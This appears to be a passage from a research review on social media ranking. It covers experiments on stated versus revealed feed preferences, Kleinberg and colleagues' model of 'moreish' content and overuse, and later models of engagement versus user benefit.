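The experiments in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tested whether people could recognize a feed built from their own values. The language model GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values, and every value had a weight between −1 and 1. A post's ranking score was calculated by multiplying each value score by that value's weight and adding the results. For someone who sets caring to 1 and power to −0.5, a post that scores 4 on caring and 2 on power gets (4 × 1) + (2 × −0.5) = 3.

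Participants then saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts side by side, one ranked by values and one in X's own order, and tried to tell which was which. In the first experiment, the researchers ranked posts by a single value that mattered to the participant, and 76.1% of answers were correct. In the second, participants set the sliders themselves, and 63.4% were correct. Guessing would give 50%, so if people guessed whenever they could not tell, they recognized the feed in about 52% of cases in the first experiment and 27% in the second. Participants who moved only one slider did better than those who moved several.

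Among the 47 people who could set all 19 sliders, the new order of posts was almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). The researchers take this as a sign that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. But X's algorithm had already selected all the posts in the pool, perhaps partly because they suited the user. The main test also measured whether people could recognize the reranked feed, not whether they preferred it.

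#### Interviews

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked people which feed they preferred. Each of the 400 participants first described a feed they would like, such as one with unbiased news. Half then answered questions from a language model about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. For someone who wanted science news, one question might be whether to leave out sensational claims or political rants. The other half got written instructions to consider the same things and described the feed again on their own.

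A language model used each description to filter and rank posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets people build their own feeds. Participants rated the top 20 posts in each of their two feeds and then compared the feeds overall. Of those who had the interview, 48% preferred the feed based on it, 29% preferred the feed from their first description, and 23% were neutral. In the group with written instructions, preferences split almost evenly.

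The interview always came after the first description, so people might have done better the second time simply through practice. The second group, which received written instructions, also got a second try but showed no clear improvement. The interview questions therefore seem to have helped people say what they wanted.

The baseline was the person's own first attempt, so the result does not show that people prefer interview-built feeds to engagement-ranked ones. The posts came from a fixed set of up to 20,000, and the ranking ignored who had written them and how recent they were. A feed that looks good for 20 posts may become repetitive after a week. Still, the experiment shows that what users say they want depends on how carefully someone asks, so a platform that gets poor results from a single text box has not shown that stated preferences are useless.

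#### A feed for someone else

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had young adults arrange a news feed for an invented person, which was meant to make them less likely to give answers that made them look good. Participants considered the feeds they arranged more satisfying and higher in quality than one designed to maximize engagement. They favoured accuracy and diversity but kept some entertaining posts that suited the person.

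Only 20 people, aged 18 to 24, took part in the final study, and the researchers had excluded anyone whose behaviour matched their stated preferences. They wanted to learn how people understand the gap between the two, so the study can't show how common it is. The screening gives a rough idea, since only 4 of the 38 people who got that far had no gap. But the researchers defined the gap by the reliability of news sources, and someone can knowingly enjoy an unreliable source. People also tend to like things they have made themselves, which may have raised the ratings of the finished feeds.

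### Feeds that people used for weeks

Longer experiments have let people use the new feeds in daily life, but the researchers decided what counted as a better feed.

#### Three feeds on Bluesky

William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 American Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed them in reverse-chronological order, and a "diversified extremity" feed reduced the influence of the most extreme and prolific users. The researchers surveyed participants weekly.

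Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% may refer to outrage. The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared.

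After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the trade-off between removing divisive content and keeping users "may be overstated". But the result may be specific to that period. Bluesky's users lean left and their candidate had just lost, so the engagement feed, which had much more politics, may have been especially unpleasant. Neither account reports a similar advantage before the election.

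The researchers also built the engagement feed themselves, to imitate those of large platforms. Meta and X can train their models on years of each person's behaviour, and a better-trained engagement feed might have been more enjoyable, or at least harder to stop using. Descriptions of the diversified feed also differ. Northwestern says it lowered the probability of toxic posts, while Brady told Kellogg Insight that it involved no decisions about content and only reduced the prominence of the loudest accounts. If Northwestern's description is right, the drop in toxic posts was partly a direct result of the feed's design.

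#### Hiding toxic posts

In the six-week experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, a browser extension hid any post or comment that a model predicted at least two in ten people would find toxic. Rafael Jiménez-Durán, one of the researchers, wrote in ProMarket that daily time spent on Facebook fell by about 9% and that a combined measure of engagement across Facebook, Twitter and YouTube fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Participants partly offset the drop by using other sites more, such as Reddit. Their own posts also became less toxic.

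To find out whether people were worse off, the researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid for a future task reading similar posts, since someone who found the posts unpleasant should ask for more. People asked for more after seeing some of the toxic posts.

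Jiménez-Durán called the welfare results mixed. The prices came from people who had read a few posts in a survey. People who spent six weeks without toxic posts may have valued the change more, or may have missed some of the arguments.

#### Six months on three platforms

The longest experiment of this kind is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026). They changed the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months, again around the 2024 election. A browser extension gave each person the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Two of these moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of them also moved down toxic posts. The other three replaced political posts with ones that both parties might value or that challenged stereotypes, or added news from reliable sources.

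Across the five alternatives, people spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.20 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly. However, people reported slightly worse experiences on social media (0.038 SD worse on an index of four questions about the past two weeks). Their well-being did not change.

The alternatives that added news (−0.068 SD) and challenged stereotypes (−0.064 SD) were mainly responsible for the worse experiences. Both brought in posts from accounts people did not follow, and Stray and colleagues suggest these may have displaced posts people valued. The version that moved toxic posts down had no significant effect on the index. A feed that researchers consider better for society can therefore be slightly worse for the people reading it, as may have happened when Facebook demoted posts that were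 "bad for the world".

The extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones, so the effect of changing the whole feed could be larger. Survey responses also fell from 5,700 before the election to 3,739 at the end, though the researchers found no sign that some groups were more likely to drop out than others.

### Long-run satisfaction

The experiments differ in what the researchers varied, in whether people used a feed or only judged it, and in how long they lasted:

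| Study | What the researchers randomized | Ranked by stated preference? | What people did | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khambatta and colleagues | Actual, ideal or random recommendation | Yes | Read one article | One session |
| Agan and colleagues, films | Time pressure and recommenders' names | No | Chose four films | Up to 15 minutes |
| *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, second experiment | Number of sliders | Yes | Judged feeds of 20 posts | One session |
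| Popowski and colleagues | Interview or written instructions | Yes | Judged feeds of 20 posts | About 40 minutes |
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | Yes | Arranged a feed for someone else | A survey and an interview |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Hiding toxic posts | No | Used the feeds | Six weeks |
| Brady and colleagues | Three feeds | No | Used the feed | Eight weeks |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings or the normal one | No | Used the feeds | Up to six months |

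No experiment in the table had people use a feed ranked by stated preference for more than one session. The evidence that people feel better off with what they ideally want comes from a single article, and the evidence from weeks of use comes from feeds that researchers designed. Together, they do not show that people would be more satisfied after months with a feed built from their own answers.

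The experiments also can't show whether people would keep using such a feed. Khambatta and colleagues' participants said they were slightly more likely to use the service again, but the study did not test this. People might choose worthy articles for a week and then return to an app with more gossip. Use could also fall at first and then recover, as watch time did when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. A one-session experiment would have recorded only the fall.

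People's answers may also change. Someone who asks for serious news might tire of it after a month or come to like it more. Khambatta and colleagues found a hint that interest can grow. Among people who would not have chosen to read the recommended article, those who had to read an ideal one were more interested in similar articles afterwards than those who had to read an actual one. The researchers had not predicted this, and they measured interest only minutes after the reading.

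A study that could answer these questions would have to be large. Ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size with one survey, researchers would need this many people in each group:

```
n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300
```

If Brady and colleagues divided their participants equally, each feed had about 670 people, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.15 SD with a single survey. Their weekly surveys would have let them detect somewhat smaller effects. Stray and colleagues had between 1,300 and 1,450 people for each new ranking, and fewer by the final survey. A large platform could recruit this many people in an afternoon, but it is difficult for academic researchers.

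## A model of users who consume more than they want

The experiments measured gaps between what people do and what they say they want, but did not explain how a company could widen such a gap while trying to please its users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers an explanation using a small mathematical model. *Management Science* published the final version in 2024.

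The model starts from the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host concludes that the guest wants more and refills the bowl. The guest may be pleased, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely conclude that the guest wanted more.

Like the host, the platform in the model aims to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Advertising revenue is not part of its objective.

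### Two selves and four numbers

Kleinberg and colleagues split the user into two decision-makers, as several older economic models of self-control do. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. The user sees a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and four numbers determine what happens:

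| Symbol | Meaning | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| v | Average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more | Value |
| W | Value of spending the same time elsewhere | Outside option |
| q | Chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more | Span |
| p | Chance, after each item, that system 1 continues automatically | Moreishness |

If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the user decides using system 2 and leaves after having had enough. A user who has had enough by system 2's standards therefore keeps scrolling until an item doesn't appeal to system 1.

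A session therefore has a wanted part, followed in some cases by an unwanted part. The user always wants the first item, wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The unwanted part begins only if the last wanted item appealed to system 1, so the user sees a first unwanted item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on. Adding up these probabilities gives the average number of items in each part:

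```
wanted items:    1 + q + q² + ...  = 1 / (1 − q)
unwanted items:  p + p² + p³ + ... = p / (1 − p)
```

A wanted item gives system 2 a net benefit of v − W, because the user could have spent the time elsewhere. An unwanted item is worth nothing to system 2 and still costs W. The expected length of a session, and system 2's net benefit or "utility" from it, are therefore:

```
length  = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
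utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)
```

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If the expected utility of a session is negative, the user doesn't open it, and session length and utility are both zero. While system 2 still wants more, the expected utility from the rest of the session is the same after each item as it was at the start, so a session worth starting is also worth continuing.

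With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| p | q | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 makes sessions three items longer and the user worse off. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 instead makes sessions five items longer and the user better off. In an A/B test that measured only session length, both changes would look like improvements.

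### Why users suddenly quit

If q stays at 0.8 and p keeps rising, the user's utility reaches zero at p = 5/6, when a session has five wanted and five unwanted items. Above that point the user stops visiting, and session length drops from 10 to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can change only p, the value that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with zero utility. The platform sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who announce one day that they are deleting their accounts.

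The collapse would look gradual in a company's totals, because people differ in what else they could do with their time. Suppose W is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 across 100 people, with v = 2 and q = 0.8. At p = 0.5, everyone visits and sees 6 items on average. At p = 0.8, only the 61 people with W below about 1.11 still visit, but they see 9 items each. The average session is 50% longer, but total consumption falls from 600 items to 550. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend tracking how many people visit as well as how long they stay.

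People usually tire of a feed gradually, but system 2 in this model loses interest all at once. In an alternative version, each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before it. System 2 then plans to leave after a certain number of items, and that number falls as p rises because staying becomes riskier. If each item is worth 80% as much as the last, with v = 2 and W = 1 as before, the average session has 4 items at p = 0. The average rises with p, except for drops of one item at about p = 0.11, 0.58 and 0.75. It reaches 6 just before the user quits, which again happens at p = 5/6. Session length is a less regular signal in this version, but sessions are still longest when the user gets nothing out of them.

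### The content manifold

A platform sets p, q and v only indirectly, by choosing things like topics, video lengths and thumbnails. Each choice produces some combination of the three numbers, and Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of feasible combinations the content manifold. The qualities that make people eat more junk food also tend to make it unhealthy, while making a salad tastier may get people to eat more of something good for them. Whether a platform can safely maximize engagement depends on whether its content is more like junk food or salad.

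Moreish content can be good for users. A funny video may appeal to system 1 and also be worth more to system 2. If v = 2 + p, with W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user is best off at p ≈ 0.55, with a utility of 6.5 from sessions of 6.2 items. Removing all the moreishness would lower utility to 5. But the longest sessions, of about 14.5 items, occur at p ≈ 0.90, where utility is zero. As a platform raised p from zero to about 0.90, sessions would keep getting longer, but the change would help users at first and then harm them.

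Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best content for the user, it must have a higher p than the best content, or a higher q and a lower v, or both. A long series of instructional videos is an example of the second case if one short video would have been enough. If the short video has v = 6 and q = 0, the user watches one item and gains 5. If the series has v = 1.5 and q = 0.75, the user watches four items and gains 2. System 1 has no effect here (p = 0), so engagement can mislead a company even about people with perfect self-control. YouTube's tennis fan, who clicked on several videos before finding the Wimbledon footage, had a similar problem.

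Maximizing engagement is fairly safe if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. If p is never above a, and v is always within b of some typical value v₀, the user loses at most:

```
2 × b × (length of the user's best session) + a × (v₀ + b) / (1 − a)
```

With v₀ = 2, a best session of 5 items, and a and b both at 0.1, the loss is at most about 1.2. If a is 0.5 instead, the limit rises to 3.1, which could be most of the benefit of using the platform. A company can't determine a or b from session lengths alone.

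### What a few surveys can reveal

A platform gets far fewer survey answers than clicks, but it may only need enough of them to learn what kind of content it has. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users after a session how happy they are with the time they spent, then checking whether satisfaction rises or falls with session length. YouTube's valued watchtime, by contrast, makes such ratings part of the target the system optimizes.

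In the model, how satisfaction changes with session length depends on whether q or p is larger. If q is larger, sufficiently long sessions are long mostly because system 2 wanted more, so satisfaction eventually rises with length. If p is larger, satisfaction eventually falls. With v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.5 and p = 0.75, average utility is 2.0 for one-item sessions, peaks at 2.2 for three items, and is −1.5 for ten. A company that saw satisfaction rise and then fall with session length could conclude that its content was valuable but very moreish.

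When p and q are equal, the answer depends on whether an item is worth more than twice the time it takes (v > 2W). In the worked example, p = q = 0.8 and v = 2W, so sessions have an average utility of 1 whether they last two items or twenty. A survey would therefore show no relationship between length and satisfaction, even though many of the items were unwanted.

Real data would be harder to interpret, because someone with a free evening gives up little by scrolling and so may both stay longer and be happier with the time spent, whatever the content. Comparing short and long sessions by the same person at similar times of day would reduce this problem.

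The company could more directly ask people how much time they had wanted to spend. If they wanted 5 items and saw 9, the 4 extra items imply that p = 4/5. But the company shouldn't simply minimize this excess, because it is zero for people who never visit, and in the example where moreish content was also more valuable, users were best off with about 1.2 unwanted items per session.

### Breaks, autoplay and the number of choices

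The design of an app also affects these numbers. Instagram has tested reminders to take a break, and in the model a break is an item with no value and no appeal to system 1, which leaves system 2's appetite for content unchanged (v = 0, p = 0, q = 1). When a platform mixes different kinds of items at random, the p, q and v of the feed are the weighted averages of theirs. If one item in five is a break, two feeds that both had v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8 change as follows:

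| Original feed | Length before | Length with breaks | Utility before | Utility with breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8 | 9 | 8.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| p = 0.5 | 6 | 6.9 | 4 | 3.1 |

The lengths include the breaks. On the very moreish feed, breaks double the user's benefit because system 2 gets more chances to leave. On the other feed, they mostly waste time. The example exaggerates the waste because it gives a break the same length as an item.

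Breaks can also help test whether users are consuming more than they want. If people often leave right after a break, system 1 was probably keeping them there. If more users choose to add breaks as a company increases engagement, the increase is probably making them worse off.

Autoplay works in the opposite direction, because it starts the next video before system 2 has had much chance to intervene. If switching it on raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) studied 76 American Netflix users and found that turning autoplay off significantly reduced viewing. Brennan Schaffner, the lead author, told UChicago News that the five-second countdown hardly gives viewers time to reconsider why they came (*UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s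 autoplay*).

The drop in viewing fits the model but doesn't prove that the lost viewing was unwanted. The small nuisance of having to press a button may also stop some people who would have been glad to watch another episode. Asking participants whether they had watched as much as they wanted would help tell these cases apart.

With autoplay off, a site like YouTube offers several videos. Having to choose interrupts system 1, but each thumbnail is a new chance to catch its attention. If each thumbnail does so with probability p, the chance that at least one of d thumbnails does is 1 − (1 − p)^d. For p = 0.1, this is 10% with one thumbnail, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Some choice is useful because more options also improve the best one available to system 2, but the number of options that maximizes engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user.

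Kleinberg and colleagues also constructed a case where the opposite is true. The user wants exactly one item. Each item on offer is worth either 1.011 or 1.05, and the time it takes is worth 1. With a single option, the user accepts either kind. A second option makes system 1 more likely to take over afterwards, so an item worth 1.011 is no longer worth the risk, and the user leaves if both options are of that kind. Average consumption falls from 1.01 items to 0.77, but the user is better off by about 0.002. Because the gain is so small, the example mainly shows that no general rule holds.

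### Evidence that people overuse social media

The model explains how overuse could happen, but not how common it is. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) measured overuse in an experiment with American adults in spring and summer 2020. An app on participants' Android phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The analysis covers 1,933 people.

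The researchers let a random 60% of participants set daily time limits for their apps, starting the next day. Participants weren't paid to set limits, but 78% still had limits strict enough to affect their use more than three weeks after the final survey. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Someone who always stops when they want to has no reason to give up money for time limits, so this is good evidence of a conflict like the one between system 1 and system 2.

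Separately, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. The lasting effect suggests that using these apps is partly a habit.

Combining the results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or 48 of 153 minutes a day. If 31% of the items in the worked example were unwanted, p would be about 0.69, so the user would be overconsuming but not close to quitting. This comparison is rough because Kleinberg and colleagues' model leaves out habits. Without habit formation, Allcott and colleagues' estimate of overuse falls from 48 minutes to about 24. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors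 via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) also found patterns of addiction in large-scale data on short-video use.

The 31% might not apply to everyone, because participants chose to join the study, it took place early in the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits. When the limits reduced time on the six apps, about half of that time went to other apps on the same phone. Overuse also varied widely. An update, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A single feed design or rule about breaks would therefore suit some users much better than others.

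People can overuse something and still benefit from it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs about $20 billion a year in the United States, and they cite estimates that individual platforms give users $50 billion to more than $300 billion in value. On these figures, the average user would resemble the one at p = 0.8 in the worked example, who wastes time but still has a reason to visit.

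*SwitchTube* (2026) surveyed social media users and found that many wanted to shift their use, for instance toward educational videos, and not just reduce it. A version of YouTube built for the study, with an interface people could adapt to their intentions, improved both their satisfaction and how well their use matched their goals. Session length can't capture such a shift, since half an hour of lectures counts the same as half an hour of gossip.

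### Do users foresee their own behaviour?

System 2 must correctly judge whether a visit will be worthwhile, but it doesn't need to know p or q. Participants in *Digital Addiction* nearly met this requirement. Those without limits or payments underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. From this, Allcott and colleagues calculated that people underestimated the strength of temptation by about 25%.

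Even a modest underestimate of unwanted consumption matters near the point of quitting. If the user in the worked example expects only three-quarters of the unwanted items that will follow, they quit at p ≈ 0.87 instead of 0.83. Just before the user quits, sessions have 11.7 items and a utility of −1.7, so the user keeps returning to a platform that makes them worse off. The freedom to leave therefore protects users less than the original model implies.

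People may also fail to act on what they foresee. Participants who were about to be paid to use their phones less correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended. Cutting back before the payments began would have made the later reduction easier, but they cut back only about 12% as much as fully forward-looking people would have.

The assumption that system 2 decides whether to open the app is more doubtful. More than 70% of participants said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, which sounds more like habit than planning. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* reports an experiment that interrupted 269 teenagers when they opened a social media app on their phones. Total daily use fell by 38.0% from its earlier level when they had to wait briefly, and by 33.8% when they had to say how long they planned to stay. The Danish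 Competition and Consumer Authority (2025), apparently describing the same experiment, gives the wait as six seconds.

A six-second wait should make little difference if people have already decided that a visit is worth their time. The drop is large, though part of it may have had other causes, since these figures compare each group with its own earlier use. If people often open the app through system 1 too, the number of visits is a weaker sign of satisfaction than Kleinberg and colleagues suggest. Companies that treat retention as a measure of long-term value have the same problem.

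Foresight could also change how people behave once they are in the app. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) presents another two-system model, in which system 2 has to engage less with tempting content so that the algorithm stops recommending it. A user who does this successfully gives the platform better data but skips things they might have enjoyed.

### Whose preferences should count?

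Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones. This has some support from Allcott and colleagues' participants, who paid to restrict their later choices and kept the restrictions for weeks. On a combined survey measure, the limits and payments also had two to three times the benefit for people who had been most interested in cutting back or had shown the most signs of addiction.

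But the same people often overrode their own limits. The limits would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but actual use fell by 22 minutes, mainly because people postponed the limits. Someone who extends a limit may be giving in to temptation, or may have learned since setting it that a friend has posted photos of a new baby. Plans can also be too ambitious. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, people felt better off after reading an article they ideally wanted, but enjoyed it less.

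Making people wait before they extend a time limit can help distinguish a change of mind from an impulse. In the limit experiment, some participants could extend a limit immediately, while others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes. If temptation fades quickly, a person who still wants more time after waiting is probably expressing a considered preference. Allcott and colleagues are analysing this part of the experiment separately.

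Neuroscience doesn't identify a real self either. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) notes that the strongest recent support is for theories of self-control as value-based choice, in which people weigh immediate and distant rewards against each other. The argument for favouring considered choices therefore has to be ethical, for example that people should be able to plan their own lives. The formulas are unaffected, because they require only that momentary choices differ from considered ones.

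Brennan (2022), in *A General Critique of Potential "Behavioral Economics" Rationales for Regulating Big Tech*, warns that policy makers who reason this way may substitute their own preferences for the public's. The same could happen at a company whose staff consider gossip a waste of time and assume their users' system 2 agrees. Letting users set their own limits avoids much of this risk, because the user decides what counts as too much.

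The results also don't require system 1's enjoyment to count for nothing. Suppose each unwanted item gives enjoyment worth e, and v already includes any such enjoyment from the wanted items. The user's utility is then:

```
utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − (W − e) × p/(1 − p)
```

With e = 0.6 and p = 0.8, utility in the worked example is 3.4 instead of 1. As long as e is less than W, a higher p still makes the user worse off, though by less. One can therefore count impulsive pleasure as a benefit and still object to a very moreish feed, if the extra items are worth less than what the person would otherwise have done.

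### Is the profit motive explanation enough?

A simpler explanation for overuse is that companies profit from it. *Algorithmic Addiction by Design* (2025) argues that platforms know of safer recommenders, such as chronological feeds, but find them less profitable. Kleinberg and colleagues don't deny that profit matters, but they leave it out of their model to show that good intentions would not be enough to prevent overuse. They thank several people for feedback, including Cristos Goodrow, the YouTube executive who described staying up late watching random videos.

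*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a "smart" pantry that learns what its owners eat and restocks itself. The manufacturer sells the pantry like any other appliance, so it gains nothing if the owners eat more. The pantry would still keep buying biscuits that someone was trying to give up, because it learns only from what gets eaten.

Profit alone also doesn't explain why users go along with it. If people always left when they'd had enough, a company could not keep them longer by making its content more moreish. It could still waste their time with content of long span and low value, but they would have good reason to switch to a competitor, though network effects may prevent them. Allcott and colleagues' 2026 update cites research suggesting that some people would prefer a platform not to exist but stay on it for fear of missing out. Such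 people can spend a lot of time on an unsatisfying platform even if their self-control never lapses.

In the model, a company that earns money from every minute of use chooses the same content as one that mistakes time spent for happiness. Both choose whatever produces the longest sessions without driving the user away. Neither engagement data nor harm to users is therefore enough to identify a company's motives. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The finding of negligence doesn't establish their motives, because a company can be negligent whether it misread its users or understood them and carried on.

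Better evidence would come from what a company does after it learns that its content is moreish. A company that had simply misunderstood its users should accept shorter sessions if they make users happier. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors* presents a simulator built to help platforms reduce addictive use. It points out that a platform could also use the simulator to promote growth, by finding when adult users tire of similar videos and keeping them just short of burnout.

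## Other models of the gap between engagement and user benefit

Kleinberg and colleagues modelled people who keep scrolling after they have had enough. Four more recent models explain the gap between engagement and benefit in other ways, and their implications for what a platform should measure conflict.

### Items people accept and items they love

A click counts the same whether the user thought the item was passable or wonderful. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) show that this alone can greatly reduce how much users benefit, even if they have perfect self-control and always choose what is best for them.

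In their model, a platform recommends two items at each visit, and the user picks one of them or does something else. Popular items have the same average value, V, for everyone. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small share of users, p, and less than nothing to the rest:

```
value of a niche item = (1 − p)/p   for a share p of users
                      = −1          for everyone else
```

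Averaged over all users, a niche item is worth zero, the same as doing something else. The value of each option also varies randomly from visit to visit. A user who sees two popular items, each with average value V, picks one of them with probability 2e^V/(1 + 2e^V). The best of the three options (either item or doing something else) is worth ln(1 + 2e^V) on average.

Besbes and colleagues prove that if p is small enough, the platform gets the most engagement by recommending only popular items. A platform that does this never learns which users love niche items. Their alternative, PEAR, starts by showing each user one popular and one niche item. It switches to popular items only after the user's choices make it less likely than at the start that they love niche items.

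Suppose that V = 1 and that 1,000 people make 100 visits each. One of them loves niche items, which are worth 999 to that person. The formulas give roughly these totals:

| | Only popular items | PEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Items chosen | 84,460 | 84,380 |
| Value to the 999 other users | 186,000 | 185,500 |
| Value to the niche fan | 190 | 99,900 |
| Total value | 186,200 | 285,400 |

Engagement falls by 0.1%, and total value rises by 53%. Besbes and colleagues get almost the same result (−0.12% and +53.4%) for a platform that gives each visit 1% less weight than the one before. As this discount shrinks, the loss of engagement approaches zero and the relative gain in value approaches 1/ln(1 + 2e^V), or 54% in this example.

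One person gets the entire gain, and everyone else loses about 0.3%. Concluding that users are better off overall therefore requires adding up value across people and believing that someone could like a kind of video 999 times as much as an ordinary one. A satisfaction survey would hardly show the change, because that person could give at most five stars.

The conflict disappears if niche tastes are more common. In this example, PEAR also increases engagement once more than about one user in 160 is a fan, because fans almost always find something they want. A platform that judged PEAR after ten visits would see higher engagement only if at least one user in 17 was a fan. Short tests therefore favour popular items, much as they favoured clickbait at Facebook.

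A platform can find the fans of niche items without a survey, but it has to offer different kinds of items side by side and record which ones people pick. Besbes and colleagues also simulated a simpler method that shows everyone a mix for a fixed number of visits, then shows each person only the type they chose more often. This method needed no information about how much users valued anything, and the results were similar when few people liked niche items. But a real platform has thousands of niches. If it had to try 50 of them on every user in the example, people with no niche tastes would choose about 6% fewer items.

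### Enrichment and temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, drop the assumption that people choose what is best for them. In their model, each item has some enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and some temptation, which is its immediate appeal. Users choose the option with the highest mix of the two, and later rate it using a different mix:

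```
choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation
rating score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation,   where f is larger than c
```

People thus give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose one. With c = 0.25, for example, four options might score:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
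| Celebrity gossip | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Scrolling on another app | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user watches it and gains 8. If it adds the gossip, the user picks that instead and gains 1. An extra recommendation can therefore leave the user worse off, which could not happen if people always chose what is best for them.

Recommending the most enriching item also fails, because the user would ignore a lecture and open another app. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, as their first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, when they had few alternatives.

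The best recommendation depends on what the user would do otherwise. The platform should recommend the item with the highest value of:

```
P(user picks it) × its enrichment + P(user doesn't) × average enrichment of the alternatives
```

Suppose the alternatives have an average choice score of 3, with a standard deviation of 1, and an average enrichment of 3. Recommending the documentary then gives an expected enrichment of 6.5, compared with 5.2 for the lecture and 1.1 for the gossip. If the alternative is studying for an exam, with an enrichment of 9, the lecture scores higher than the documentary (9.3 versus 8.3), mainly because the student will probably ignore it and go back to work. Few companies would want a recommender that sometimes picks items because users are likely to ignore them.

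#### Telling the two apart

The platform can't observe enrichment or temptation, but it can infer them by comparing choices with ratings. With c = 0.25 and f = 0.75, the two equations give:

```
enrichment = (3 × rating score − choice score) / 2
temptation = (3 × choice score − rating score) / 2
```

The documentary's rating score is 6.5 and its choice score is 3.5, so the formulas recover its enrichment of 8 and temptation of 2. In practice, c and f are also unknown and differ between people. Anwar and colleagues estimate all the unknowns together by adjusting the model until it predicts people's ratings well and rarely scores an option they rejected above the one they chose.

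The platform must also learn how enriching people's alternatives are, and it can only do so by asking about their time elsewhere. None of the company surveys described so far includes such a question. The method also assumes that an alternative's enrichment is unrelated to its choice score. Since enrichment is part of that score, this holds only if more enriching alternatives are also less tempting, by just enough to offset their greater enrichment.

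Anwar and colleagues tested their recommender on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. The data doesn't include which recommended films people passed over, so the researchers treated each rating in a sample as a choice and simulated the list that a ratings-based recommender might have shown. They then estimated how tempting each film was and simulated 50 further choices per user. Their recommender produced more enrichment than ranking by ratings or by clicks.

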